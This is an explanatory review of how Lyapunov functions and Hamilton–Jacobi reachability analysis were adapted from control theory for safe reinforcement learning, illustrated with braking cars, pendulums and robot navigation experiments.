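# How Lyapunov and reachability methods were brought from control theory into machine learning

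## Stability, safe sets and reinforcement learning

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as aircraft, chemical plants and robot arms. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, from the rewards or costs that follow its actions. Both are about choosing good actions in a system that responds to them. Control engineers typically start with equations for the system and try to prove that it will behave as intended, whereas RL researchers typically start without the equations and try to achieve high rewards or low costs.

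Control engineers have two established tools for proving that a system is stable or safe. The first is the Lyapunov function, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov devised in the late 19th century to show that a system settles down. The second is reachability analysis, which identifies the situations from which a system can still avoid disaster. Over roughly the last 25 years, some researchers have adapted both tools for systems that learn. Two small examples, a number that shrinks at every step and a car that brakes before a wall, can explain most of the concepts they used.

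### States, policies and values

The *state* of a system is what you need to know about it now to predict what it does next. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. An *action* is something the controller can do, such as pressing the brake. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state s and the action a into the next state, f(s, a). If the dynamics are random, they give a probability for each possible next state.

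A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Control engineers call it a controller, and they write x and u for the state and action where RL researchers write s and a. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) includes a conversion table. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the system runs by itself. Engineers call the system and policy together the closed loop.

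In RL each step also brings a reward r(s, a), and the aim is a policy that collects the largest total over time. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. The *value function* V gives, for each state, the total that the best policy would collect from there on. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(f(s, a)) ]

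The value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Suppose each minute of a drive home has a reward of −1, with no discount. The value of a junction is then minus the number of minutes home by the fastest road, and the equation means that the fastest drive home takes one minute plus the time of the fastest drive home from wherever the car is after that minute.

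This equation, like Lyapunov's method, is local in that it relates each state only to its immediate successors. Many RL algorithms depend on this property because it lets them correct their estimate of V after a single step, without waiting for the trajectory to end.

### Lyapunov functions

To show that a system settles at some resting point, one could follow its path from every starting state, but there are usually infinitely many of those. Lyapunov's method needs only one function. Take the closed loop, with dynamics f, and look for a continuous function V of the state such that

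- V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else;
- V never rises along the system's path, so that V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) for every state x.

Such a V is a *Lyapunov function*. A path that starts near the resting point cannot go far from it, because V would have to rise. Kushwaha and Biron note that the two conditions do not prove that the system reaches the resting point, since V might stop falling along the way. To prove that, they require V to drop at every step by an amount that grows with the distance from the resting point. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) compare V to energy that a system keeps losing, like the tension in a wristwatch's spring, where one can be sure that the watch will stop without knowing exactly when.

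In a simple example, x becomes 0.9x at each step and the Lyapunov function is V = x². After one step, V is (0.9x)² = 0.81x², so it falls by 19% a step from any starting point. After k steps, V is 0.81^k times its initial value. This tends to zero, so x also tends to zero, and proving this doesn't require simulating the path.

The method is more useful when the path is unpredictable than in this example, which is easy to simulate. If an outsider chooses a new factor between −0.9 and 0.9 at every step, nobody can predict where x will be after five steps. But V still falls by at least 19% each time, and if x starts at 10, it is certain to be within 1 of zero after 22 steps. This makes the method attractive for machine learning, because the proof covers every behaviour that meets the one-step condition, including that of a learner whose inner workings nobody understands.

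Many systems settle only if they start close enough to the resting point. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system returns there. For example, suppose each step replaces x with x³. Starting from 0.9, x goes to 0.73, 0.39, 0.06 and on towards zero, but starting from 1.1, it goes to 1.33, 2.36, 13.1 and keeps growing. With V = x² again, the next value of V is x⁶, or V³, which is smaller than V exactly when V is between 0 and 1. The region of attraction is therefore everything between −1 and 1.

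For harder systems, engineers use the same idea to estimate the region from which the system returns to rest. They look for a level c such that V falls everywhere in the set where V ≤ c, except at the resting point itself. No path can leave that set, because V would have to rise on the way out. The true region may be much larger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) works through the example of a damped spring whose position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. It uses V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v², for which the set where V ≤ 1 lies inside those limits. A spring that starts in this set always stays within the limits, but so does a spring that starts from some states outside the set.

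The hard part is finding V, for which there is no general method. A computer can search for one automatically when the dynamics are polynomials, but Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high. Once found, V gives the engineer a guarantee, which is often enough. In *Underactuated Robotics*, his MIT course notes, Tedrake (2024) remarks that in many cases people do not care about the optimal controller and would be satisfied with any that is sure to do the job.

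### A car in front of a wall

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that neither stability nor safety guarantees the other. A drone that circles forever in an empty sky is safe, but it never settles. A robot arm can be stable, reliably returning to its resting position, and still knock somebody over on the way.

Reachability analysis starts from the *failure set*, the states that the system must never enter. The *margin function* is the signed distance to that set, positive outside it and negative inside. For a car heading straight at a wall, the margin is the distance d from the front of the car to the wall, and a negative d would mean that the front of the car is inside the wall.

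Distance alone leaves out speed. A car at speed v whose brakes can slow it by at most a needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed meanwhile is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s² that makes 4 seconds and 40 metres. The car is safe if d is at least v²/(2a), and otherwise no driver can save it. All the cars in this table travel at 20 m/s, and all of them brake as hard as they can from now on:

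| Distance to the wall now | d − v²/(2a) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 m | stops 10 m short of the wall |
| 40 m | 0 m | stops at the wall with nothing to spare |
| 30 m | −10 m | hits the wall after 2 seconds, at 10 m/s |
| 10 m | −30 m | hits the wall after half a second, at 17 m/s |

The car at 30 metres has hit nothing and has clear road in front of it, so its state lies outside the failure set, but it can no longer avoid failure. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. With these brakes, it would need about 200 metres to stop. A check that only detects failures that have already happened would pass both cars.

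The *safe set* is the set of states from which some policy can avoid the failure set for ever. For the car it consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2a), and the middle column of the table measures how far inside or outside it a car is. That column has a second meaning. Under full braking the distance to the wall after t seconds is d − vt + at²/2. It shrinks until the car stops at t = v/a, and at that moment it equals

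V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a)

So V is the car's smallest distance to the wall under full braking. (When V is negative, it measures how far past the wall the car would go if it could roll through.) Softer braking lengthens the stop and makes the smallest distance smaller. V is therefore the largest minimum distance that any policy can achieve, and reachability analysis computes value functions of this kind. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters that can serve robots of different builds, defines V the same way for any system. It takes the lowest margin along each path, then the highest of these values over all policies. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the same formula for a robot and a wall, and observes that V is less than the current distance to the wall by exactly the braking distance.

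This value function has a Bellman equation of its own. Write m(s) for the margin:

V(s) = min { m(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The ordinary equation adds up rewards, so a long run of good moments can offset one crash. This one keeps the minimum, which no number of good moments can raise. The car example satisfies the equation. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, V is 10. After a second of full braking, the car is 32.5 metres away at 15 m/s, and V is still 32.5 − 22.5 = 10. After a second of coasting instead, it is 30 metres away at 20 m/s, and V is −10. Coasting for one second has taken the car out of the safe set, which anyone who knew V could have predicted by looking one step ahead. A safety filter, which overrides another policy's action only when safety requires it, can decide when to intervene by comparing the values of V that different actions lead to.

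Some safe states are easy to identify. A car parked in front of a wall is safe at any distance, provided that it never moves. Finding the whole safe set, or at least a piece large enough to work in, is hard. The size of that piece depends on the backup policy used to keep the system safe. For example, a driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from a speed at which the car could stop in 40.

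The safe set also depends on things the controller cannot control. *Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability*, the form of the analysis that matters most for machine learning, treats the calculation as a game in which the controller tries to keep the margin up and an opponent tries to push it down. The opponent stands for wind, other traffic or errors in the model. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where each crew has to allow for the worst that the other might do. The paper calls the states from which the opponent can force a failure the "effective" unsafe set. Suppose a wet road may cut the car's braking to 4 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance is then 50 metres, so a car at 45 metres, which was safe on a dry road, now falls outside the safe set. The car's case can be calculated by hand. For a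 robot with many state variables, a computer has to solve the equation numerically, and on a grid the work grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Papers in this field differ in their terminology and sign conventions. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the "safe set" as the states with no violation at the present moment, so the car at 30 metres counts as safe. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the sign, so that a positive value means failure. The letter V may stand for a value function, a Lyapunov function or a safety value, and sometimes for two of them in one paper.

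### What learning takes away

Everything so far has assumed known dynamics and a policy that stays put. A system that learns by trial and error usually has neither.

The condition V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) depends on the dynamics f, so someone who doesn't know f can check it only at states the system has already visited. A wrong f is worse than none because it can lead to a false proof of safety. For example, a driver travelling at 20 m/s who believes the brakes deliver 5 m/s², when they deliver 4, will calculate that it is safe to start braking 40 metres from a wall, and will hit it at about 9 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it.

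The policy also changes during learning. A Lyapunov function normally certifies the stability of only one closed loop, and every policy update creates a new one. Perkins and Barto noted in 2002 that learning systems often perform badly at first, many algorithms do not improve steadily, and most come with no guarantee on the quality of control during learning. Even after learning stops, it may be difficult to determine whether the final policy is safe in every situation. For systems with infinitely many states, this question is in general undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it in all cases.

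A learner also has to explore, trying actions whose results it does not know, to find out whether they are better. A common rule, which Perkins and Barto used in their robot-arm trials, is to act at random on one step in ten. This does little harm in most states, but for a car at 42 metres and 20 m/s, a tenth of a second without braking uses up the last two metres of V. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) therefore ask for safety during training as well as deployment. They want a robot to avoid actions that irrevocably harm its hardware, whether exploratory or not.

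A large enough penalty for crashing eventually teaches the learner to avoid the wall. But the penalty comes at impact, seconds after the last action that could have prevented the crash, and RL algorithms must learn from crashes before they can trace the penalty back to that action. Limiting the expected cost of failures, as in the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), does not solve this problem either. Kushwaha and Biron stress that a limit on an expected total is weaker than a rule that must hold at every step, since the average can be acceptable even when some runs end in a crash.

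### What counts as a deliberate import

People who work on similar problems often reach similar ideas, so a resemblance between a learning method and a control method is weak evidence that one came from the other. Hsu and colleagues complain of occasional reinvention even within the field of safe control. A method counts as a deliberate import only if its developers cite the control result, use its theorem and keep its conditions. They must state what has to hold for the theorem to apply, and then build the learning system so that it does hold or admit where it may not. A network trained with a penalty named after Lyapunov would not qualify without an argument that the function falls along the system's path. Perkins and Barto's work clearly qualifies, because they trace their idea to a 1960 survey of Lyapunov's method by the control theorists Rudolf Kalman and John Bertram, prove theorems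 of the same type for an agent whose choices they treat as unknown, and acknowledge that their examples assume known dynamics. They drew on control theory because, in their view, it is "a mistake to ignore" the tools that control theorists, engineers and roboticists have developed.

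## Lyapunov functions that limit what a learning agent may do

One way to keep a Lyapunov guarantee while the policy changes is to allow the agent only actions that lower the Lyapunov function. The function then falls whichever action the agent picks.

### Switching between proven controllers

The idea came from Sascha Engelbrecht, a postdoc in Andrew Barto's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) observed that a controller designed with Lyapunov's method is sure to bring the system to its target, but the design doesn't account for the time, energy or wear this takes. RL algorithms are designed to minimise these, but when the states are continuous, popular algorithms such as Q-learning can diverge and may never bring the system to its target. They proposed having experts ensure that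 the system reaches its target and using RL to reduce the time, energy or wear involved.

In the 2002 version, the agent does not choose motor commands directly. Once a second, it chooses which of several ready-made controllers will run the system for the next second. Experts design these controllers so that each of them lowers the same Lyapunov function L during its turn. Perkins and Barto prove the following theorem for a target set T, a function L that is positive everywhere outside T, and a fixed amount Δ > 0:

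*If, from every state outside T, every available action leads either into T or to a state where L is lower by at least Δ, then the system reaches T within L(s)/Δ steps (rounded up) from any state s.*

Suppose L starts at 2 and Δ is 0.05. If the system were still outside T after 40 steps, L would have fallen by at least 2, to zero or less. But L is positive outside T, so the system must have entered T by then.

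This argument holds however the agent makes its choices, so it covers an agent that is still learning, one that explores at random, and one that has learned to make the wrong choices. All of them arrive within 40 steps, and none can reach a state where L is higher than it was at the start. The guarantee depends on all the controllers lowering the same function. If each had its own, one controller could undo the progress of another, and an agent that kept switching between them might never arrive.

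For systems with random disturbances, requiring a guaranteed drop in L at every step is often too strict. A second theorem requires only that L has an upper limit and that each step has at least some fixed chance of lowering it by Δ. The system then eventually reaches T with probability 1, but there is no guaranteed limit on how long this takes. Perkins and colleagues had used a similar result in 2000 to give the learner more freedom. In the loosest of their three designs, a weighted random choice at each step determines whether the learner or a proven controller acts, and the learner may take any action.

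That guarantee can mean very little in practice. If the proven controller acts on 1% of steps and needs ten turns in a row to be sure of reaching the target, the chance that it gets them in any given ten steps is 1 in 10^20. The system reached its target quickly because of the learner's own skill. When given the most freedom, the learner ended up about 6% faster than the proven controller alone.

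### The pendulum experiments

The main test was a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to swing from hanging to upright. The motor's torque is at most 0.225, in units where gravity pulls with a torque of up to 1, so it cannot lift the pendulum directly. It has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. If θ is the angle from upright and ω the speed of rotation, the energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ω²/2

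The energy E is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. Perkins and Barto take L = 2 − E. Energy changes at a rate of ω times the torque, so pushing in the direction of motion always adds some. But at certain angles the motor's torque and gravity cancel out, and near them a slow pendulum may gain hardly any energy. The controllers therefore halve their torque near those angles. Both a strong controller and a weak one, which pushes half as hard, then add at least a fixed amount of energy per second from any state. When the energy reaches 2, the motor stops and the pendulum coasts to the top.

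Four agents learned the task with different sets of options, in 25 runs of 20,000 trials each. A test trial with no learning or exploration followed each learning trial. A trial ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the top.

| What the agent could choose from | First 10 tests: share that reached the top | First 10 tests: mean time | Last 1,000 tests: mean time | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
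| Strong or weak energy-raising controller | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same two, or constant torque in either direction | 96% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torque in either direction | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torque, or a controller that balances near the top; no automatic coasting | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

The first agent performed well from the start, when it had learned almost nothing. It also outperformed its best component, the strong controller, which takes 24.8 seconds on its own.

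The second agent had the same two controllers available but could ignore them, and some of its test trials timed out. None of its learning trials did, because it explored by acting at random on one step in ten and so used the energy-raising controllers often enough to reach the top. Without exploration, it was no longer guaranteed to get there. The experiment shows that the benefit comes from removing bad options, since having good ones available was not enough.

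The agent with the full guarantee ended up 12% slower than the one with the least help (21.0 seconds against 18.7, in the second-to-last column). Near the end of each swing the pendulum moves slowly, so pushing it along adds little energy. Pushing against the motion is faster in the long run, because the pendulum turns round sooner and spends more time at speed. But this briefly lowers the energy, so neither of the fully guaranteed agent's controllers does it. That agent partly compensated by switching to its weak controller, which let the pendulum turn round sooner.

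Perkins and Barto got a similar result with a simulated three-joint robot arm. Only one of the original controllers was sure to lower L, so they wrapped the others to make them safe. A wrapped controller could act only while it lowered L fast enough; otherwise the proven controller took over. Each trial was scored by a penalty that combined distance from the goal with the torque used. In the last 100 rounds of tests, the penalty averaged 320 with the constraint and 284 without, compared with 434 for the proven controller alone. The worst single test trial had a penalty of about 2,400 with the constraint and 245,000 without. The constraint therefore raised the average penalty by 13% but cut the worst by a factor of about 100.

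Experts have to supply both the Lyapunov function and the controllers that lower it. The analysis also requires known dynamics, and Perkins and Barto admit that this weakens the case for the method. If the dynamics are known, the agent can train in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. Safety during learning matters most when the dynamics are unknown, but for that case they could only conjecture that the same design would work with a single Lyapunov function valid for a whole class of possible systems.

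*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies switching with unknown dynamics, but only for linear systems. Each mode of the system has its own stabilising policy and its own Lyapunov function. The Lyapunov value can therefore jump at a switch even though the state does not, so the proof has to compare the two functions there. The paper also bounds the regret, which is how much worse the controller performs because it doesn't know the dynamics in advance.

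### A budget instead of a resting point

In 2018, after a lull of some years, Chow and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Brain revived Lyapunov functions for a different purpose. They criticized earlier work for requiring people to craft the functions by hand, without principled guidelines. They wanted an algorithm that could construct them for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs).

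In a CMDP, the agent tries to minimise one total cost while keeping a second one within a budget. Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly. Each move costs 1, and each collision with an obstacle incurs a separate constraint cost d of 1. With a budget d₀ = 5, a policy is acceptable if the expected number of collisions on the way is at most five.

The budget is difficult to enforce because it applies to the whole trip, while the robot chooses one move at a time. Whether it can risk a collision now depends on how many may follow. The simplest solution is to divide the budget equally over the longest possible trip. With 200 steps, this allows an expected 0.025 collisions per step, so the robot can hardly ever cross an obstacle on purpose, even where one collision would avoid a long detour and leave four more in the budget.

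The standard approach is the *Lagrangian method*, which multiplies the constraint cost by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary cost. During training, λ rises when the policy exceeds the constraint threshold and falls when it is below it. Chow and colleagues object that this makes the policy safe only in the limit. Before then, λ may be too low, so a robot that trains in the real world may have to act on an unsafe policy. The search for the right λ can also be numerically unstable.

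Joshua Achiam and colleagues published a newer alternative, *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), in 2017. It changes the policy only slightly at each update and uses an approximation of the constraint to keep the new policy within budget. The Google team credited CPO with safety during training, but found its convergence hard to analyse and the method hard to transfer to other RL algorithms.

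Their own method starts from a baseline policy that already meets the budget, however slow or timid it is. A Lyapunov function relative to this baseline is any non-negative function L of the state that is zero once the trip has ended, is at most d₀ at the starting state x₀, and satisfies, in every state x,

d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

Here x′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible outcomes when the baseline acts. One can read L(x) as the budget remaining at x. It must cover the collision cost at x plus the average value of L at the next state.

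Now take any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state. Applying the inequality at the start, then at the next state, and so on gives

L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + E[L(x₁)] ≥ d(x₀) + E[d(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)] ≥ …

When the trip ends, L is zero and only the collision costs remain on the right. Their expected total is therefore at most L(x₀), which is at most the budget. This replaces a limit on the whole trip with a separate check in each state, as Lyapunov's method does for stability. At each step, L falls on average by at least the constraint cost just incurred, whereas in Perkins and Barto's theorem it falls by a fixed amount.

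### Choosing the slack

The most obvious choice for L(x) is the expected number of future collisions when following the baseline from x. This makes the two sides of the inequality equal. If the baseline has three expected collisions in total, any policy that passes the check will have at most three, leaving at least two fifths of the budget unused.

Chow and colleagues therefore add some slack ε(x) to the constraint cost in each state and recompute L for the baseline with this added cost. The new policy may then be riskier than the baseline by up to ε(x) in each state. The average total slack that the baseline accumulates over a trip must not exceed the unused part of the budget. Within this limit, a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) maximises the sum of the slacks. More slack allows more policies, so the best one is more likely to be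 among them.

The exact solution is rather strange, because it puts all the slack in the single state that the baseline visits least. With two collisions unused and a state that the baseline enters once in 100 trips, the slack would be 200 there and zero everywhere else. The paper also derives the best slack that is the same in every state:

ε = (budget − baseline's expected constraint cost) / baseline's expected number of steps

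If the budget is 5 collisions and the baseline averages 3 collisions and 20 steps per trip, then ε is (5 − 3)/20 = 0.1. L therefore starts at 3 + 20 × 0.1 = 5, which equals the budget.

Suppose that halfway through, in a state with no obstacle, the baseline has 10 steps left and expects one more collision. L is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 there. The robot can now consider three moves:

| Next move | Steps left afterwards (baseline) | Collisions left afterwards (baseline) | L at the next state | Does the check allow it? |
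|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline's own move | 9 | 1 | 1.9 | yes |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | yes |
| Riskier shortcut | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | only some of the time |

The first shortcut adds half a collision but passes because it saves five steps' worth of slack. The riskier shortcut fails if the robot always takes it, since 2.4 is more than 2. But the limit applies to the average, so the robot may take it with a probability of up to 20% and make the baseline's move otherwise.

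Even with good slack, the best policy may fail the check. The paper proves that a suitable L admits an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to optimal. Verifying that condition would require a good estimate of how far the baseline is from an optimal policy that hasn't been found yet, a difficulty the paper acknowledges.

Two algorithms repeat this procedure. *Safe policy iteration* computes L for the current policy, then finds in each state the mix of actions that passes the check at the lowest ordinary cost. The result becomes the new baseline. Each policy stays within budget and is at least as good as the one before, although the sequence may stop short of the optimum. *Safe value iteration* updates an estimate of the optimal costs instead of fully evaluating each policy. Its policies also stay within budget, but the paper does not prove that each improves on the last.

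Both procedures need known dynamics and a list of all the states. The deep RL versions, safe DQN and safe DPI, replace the exact quantities with neural network estimates of the ordinary cost, the constraint cost and the number of steps left. They solve the small optimisation problem only in sampled states, then train a policy network to imitate the solutions.

### Results on the grid

The test used a 25-by-25 grid with randomly placed obstacles, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. With known dynamics, the conservative methods, including the one that divided the budget equally, stayed within budget but hardly improved on their cautious baseline. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal on most grids but exceeded the budget as obstacles became denser. Safe policy iteration stayed within budget and performed well at every density, but safe value iteration performed worse on crowded grids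 for numerical reasons.

An exact method can solve problems of this size, but slowly. On a 60-by-60 grid, it took over 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds (60 rounds of about 25 seconds each).

In the learning experiments, the agents did not know the dynamics, and some saw only an image of the grid. Chow and colleagues started the agents from a randomised policy to make the task harder. This removed the theorem's first premise, a baseline known to be safe, so the algorithms had to find a safe policy before they could preserve one. Once they had found it, all later policies in these experiments remained safe. The Lagrangian agents often had lower rewards and exceeded the budget more during training, even though the team had tuned λ by an extensive search.

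### Continuous actions and a real robot

A robot's motors accept any speed within a range, so the agent can't choose from a list of actions. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), Chow, Nachum and colleagues adapted the method to policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the parameters of a policy network directly. They enforced the check in two ways.

The first method corrects the network's parameters after each update. There are infinitely many states to check, so the algorithm replaces the separate inequalities with one average over sampled states. With constant slack, this is the same constraint that CPO uses, so CPO, apart from one step of its update, is a special case of the Lyapunov method. The proof needs the inequality to hold in every state, so it doesn't cover the averaged constraint, which can be met even when some states violate the inequality.

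The second way corrects the action itself. A final layer of the network checks whether taking the proposed action instead of the baseline's would add more expected constraint cost than the slack allows. If so, the layer changes the proposed action by the smallest amount that brings it within the limit. Suppose the baseline would drive at 1 m/s, each extra 1 m/s adds 0.5 to the expected constraint cost, and the slack is 0.1. The highest permitted speed is then 1.2 m/s, so the layer reduces a proposed 1.5 m/s to 1.2 m/s and leaves a proposed 1.1 m/s unchanged. The layer approximates the constraint as linear near the baseline's action, so it is accurate only for actions close to the baseline's.

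The team tested both on simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged runner earned rewards for speed but incurred a constraint cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The budget was 50 for 200 steps, so the runner could speed on a quarter of its steps and still count as safe. Across the tasks, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the constraint cost under the budget, while the Lagrangian method tended to hover around it. The Lagrangian method earned more reward in one version of a circling task, but with more violations, and matched the Lyapunov methods' reward in another version.

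The comparison with CPO was less direct because the team ran a variant of the algorithm that is the same as the first of their own two methods. The variant omits CPO's line search, which shortens an update that goes too far. The team left it out to avoid the extra computation and to compare algorithms that train in the same way, so the results cannot show how the original CPO would have performed.

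The hardest test was navigation in an office building. The constraint cost measured the energy of collisions, with a limit of 100, and the robot had only noisy distance readings and the relative position of its goal. Every algorithm, including the Lyapunov ones, was over the limit at the end of training in simulation. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors, randomness and a limit they came to think was too strict. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal within the limit more often than the other methods did.

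One of the trained policies then drove a real Fetch robot for 500 metres through an office, in five repetitions of 12 tasks. The robot avoided furniture and people, and several times it stopped when it could not find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way not seen in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. This is encouraging, but 500 metres without serious trouble is weak evidence about rare accidents.

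### What the certificate still guarantees

In 2002, Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions to prove that a system reaches its target. In 2018, Chow and colleagues used them to prove that a trip's expected constraint cost is within budget, assuming that every trip ends within some maximum time. A robot can meet this second guarantee by wandering about harmlessly until time runs out. If the budget is five collisions per trip, a robot that has none on nine trips and 50 on the tenth also meets it, because its average is five.

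A modification in the paper's appendix partly solves this problem. It adds a marker to the state that records whether the robot has already entered a dangerous area, and it counts only the first entry. The expected cost is then the probability of ever entering one, so a budget of 0.01 allows the robot to do so on at most one trip in 100. This is closer to what people usually mean by safety.

The larger weakness comes from the neural networks. The proof requires the inequality to hold for the L in use, but a network only estimates the quantities in it, and small errors add up along the trip. If the true left-hand side exceeds L by 0.05 at each step, a trip of 20 steps can lead to six collisions instead of the five that the proof allows in the example above. In 2019 Chow and colleagues offered two remedies. The algorithm can temporarily reduce only the constraint cost when a policy goes over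 budget, or it can use a smaller budget from the start as a margin for error. Both are sensible, but neither restores the proof, because nobody knows how large the errors are.

Kushwaha and Biron list as a main open problem for Lyapunov methods whether certificates remain valid under function approximation and in states unlike those in the training data. Some recent work has returned to the original goal of stability and tries to learn L together with the policy. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) presents a way to do this with less data. Earlier methods of this kind could learn L only from the current policy's behaviour, whereas this one can reuse data from older policies. It improved two standard algorithms on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, but using data more efficiently does not by itself prove that the learned function is correct.

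Limited data cannot make stability certain, so *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives a probabilistic guarantee that holds after a finite number of samples. It also shows that if the cost serves as the Lyapunov function, REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient algorithms, already pushes the policy towards one that can stabilise the system. REINFORCE gives no indication of when it has succeeded, so the paper supplies conditions under which the policy stabilises the system and a version of the algorithm that aims to meet them.

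## Certifying a learned controller with a learned model

Chow and colleagues' proof does not carry over to neural networks because nobody knows how large the networks' errors are. A learner can allow for the worst case if its prediction errors have a known limit. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues had already designed such a learner in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). It needs one controller that works near the resting point and a limit on the error of the model it learns from data, whereas Perkins and Barto needed known dynamics and a set of ready-made controllers that are safe everywhere.

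### Predictions with an error band

The method splits the dynamics into a rough model from physics and an unknown correction. For a pendulum, the rough model might have the wrong mass and leave out friction. The agent learns the correction from noisy measurements of how the system responds to its actions.

It does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that fits a function to noisy data and gives a standard deviation for every prediction. The user chooses how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other, which usually depends on how close the inputs are. A measurement then greatly reduces the uncertainty of predictions for similar states but hardly changes it for distant ones. The predicted next position might be 1.6 ± 0.05 in a state the agent has often visited, and 1.6 ± 0.5 in one it has never been near. A group at Berkeley used Gaussian processes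 in a similar role for quadrotors.

The error band extends β standard deviations to either side of the prediction. It has to be wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true next state for every state and action at once, however many measurements the agent has taken. For a Gaussian process, the paper uses

β = B + 4r √(I + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here r is the noise level, I is the amount of information the measurements can provide about the correction, and B is a limit on how large and irregular the correction is. More data shrink the standard deviation but can't establish B, because the correction could always vary unexpectedly between measurements. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed value of B.

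### Checking a grid

Suppose V is a Lyapunov function for the rough model. The *level set* for a level c is the set of states where V ≤ c. The aim is to find a c such that V decreases from every state in the level set to every possible next state in the error band.

A level set contains infinitely many states, so the computer checks a grid of them and adds a margin for the states in between. The margin comes from a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast a function can change. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.05 changes the output by at most 0.1. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the one-step change in V, and let τ be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The condition at each grid point x is then

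highest V within the next state's error band < V(x) − Lτ

If all the grid points in a level set pass, V falls at every state in the set except the resting point. The set then lies within the true system's region of attraction, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For example, suppose a system has one state variable, x, and V is the distance of x from zero. If the grid points are 0.1 apart, then τ is 0.05. If L is 2, the margin is then 0.1.

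| Grid point | Predicted next state | Error band | Smallest possible fall in V | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | ± 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3.0 | 2.6 | ± 0.35 | 0.05 | no |
| 3.0, after more measurements | 2.6 | ± 0.1 | 0.3 | yes |

If 3.0 is the first grid point to fail, the certified set extends to 2.9. Points further out don't count even if they pass, because a path from there could get stuck around 3.0. Very close to zero, V is too small to fall by 0.1, so no grid point there can pass. The proof therefore assumes from the start that a small region around the resting point is safe, relying on the initial controller.

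### Exploring inside the certified set

Perkins and Barto's agent could only take actions that lower the Lyapunov function. This agent may also take actions that raise it, as long as the worst-case next state stays inside the certified set. From 2.0, it may try an action that should lead to 2.6 ± 0.2, since the current policy can bring the system back from 2.8, but not one that should lead to 2.6 ± 0.4, since 3.0 is outside the set.

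The agent picks the permitted combination of state and action whose outcome is most uncertain. Measuring that outcome narrows the error band there, so more grid points may pass and the certified set can grow. The agent also updates its policy, ideally to the one with the largest certifiable set.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this procedure never drives the system out of its true region of attraction, again with probability at least 1 − δ. They also show that the agent learns while staying safe. After a finite number of measurements, it has explored at least as much as a hypothetical learner that has the same starting point but knows the next value of V to within a small error ε throughout its safe set.

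Finding the best policy in this sense is computationally intractable, so the practical version adjusts a neural network policy by gradient descent. It minimises the expected cost plus a penalty on the worst-case change in V, then computes the largest certifiable set for the new policy. If the set has shrunk, the agent can go back to the old policy. This version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

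The practical version also gets V from reinforcement learning. If every step away from the resting point has a positive cost and future costs are not discounted, the Bellman equation implies that the total future cost falls at each step by the cost just incurred. The total future cost is therefore a Lyapunov function.

### The pendulum test

The test task was to balance a simulated pendulum upright. Its motor was too weak to recover once the pendulum leaned beyond a certain angle. The rough model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too gently and could recover only from small deviations. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the certified set was much larger and the new policy brought the pendulum upright with far smaller deviations.

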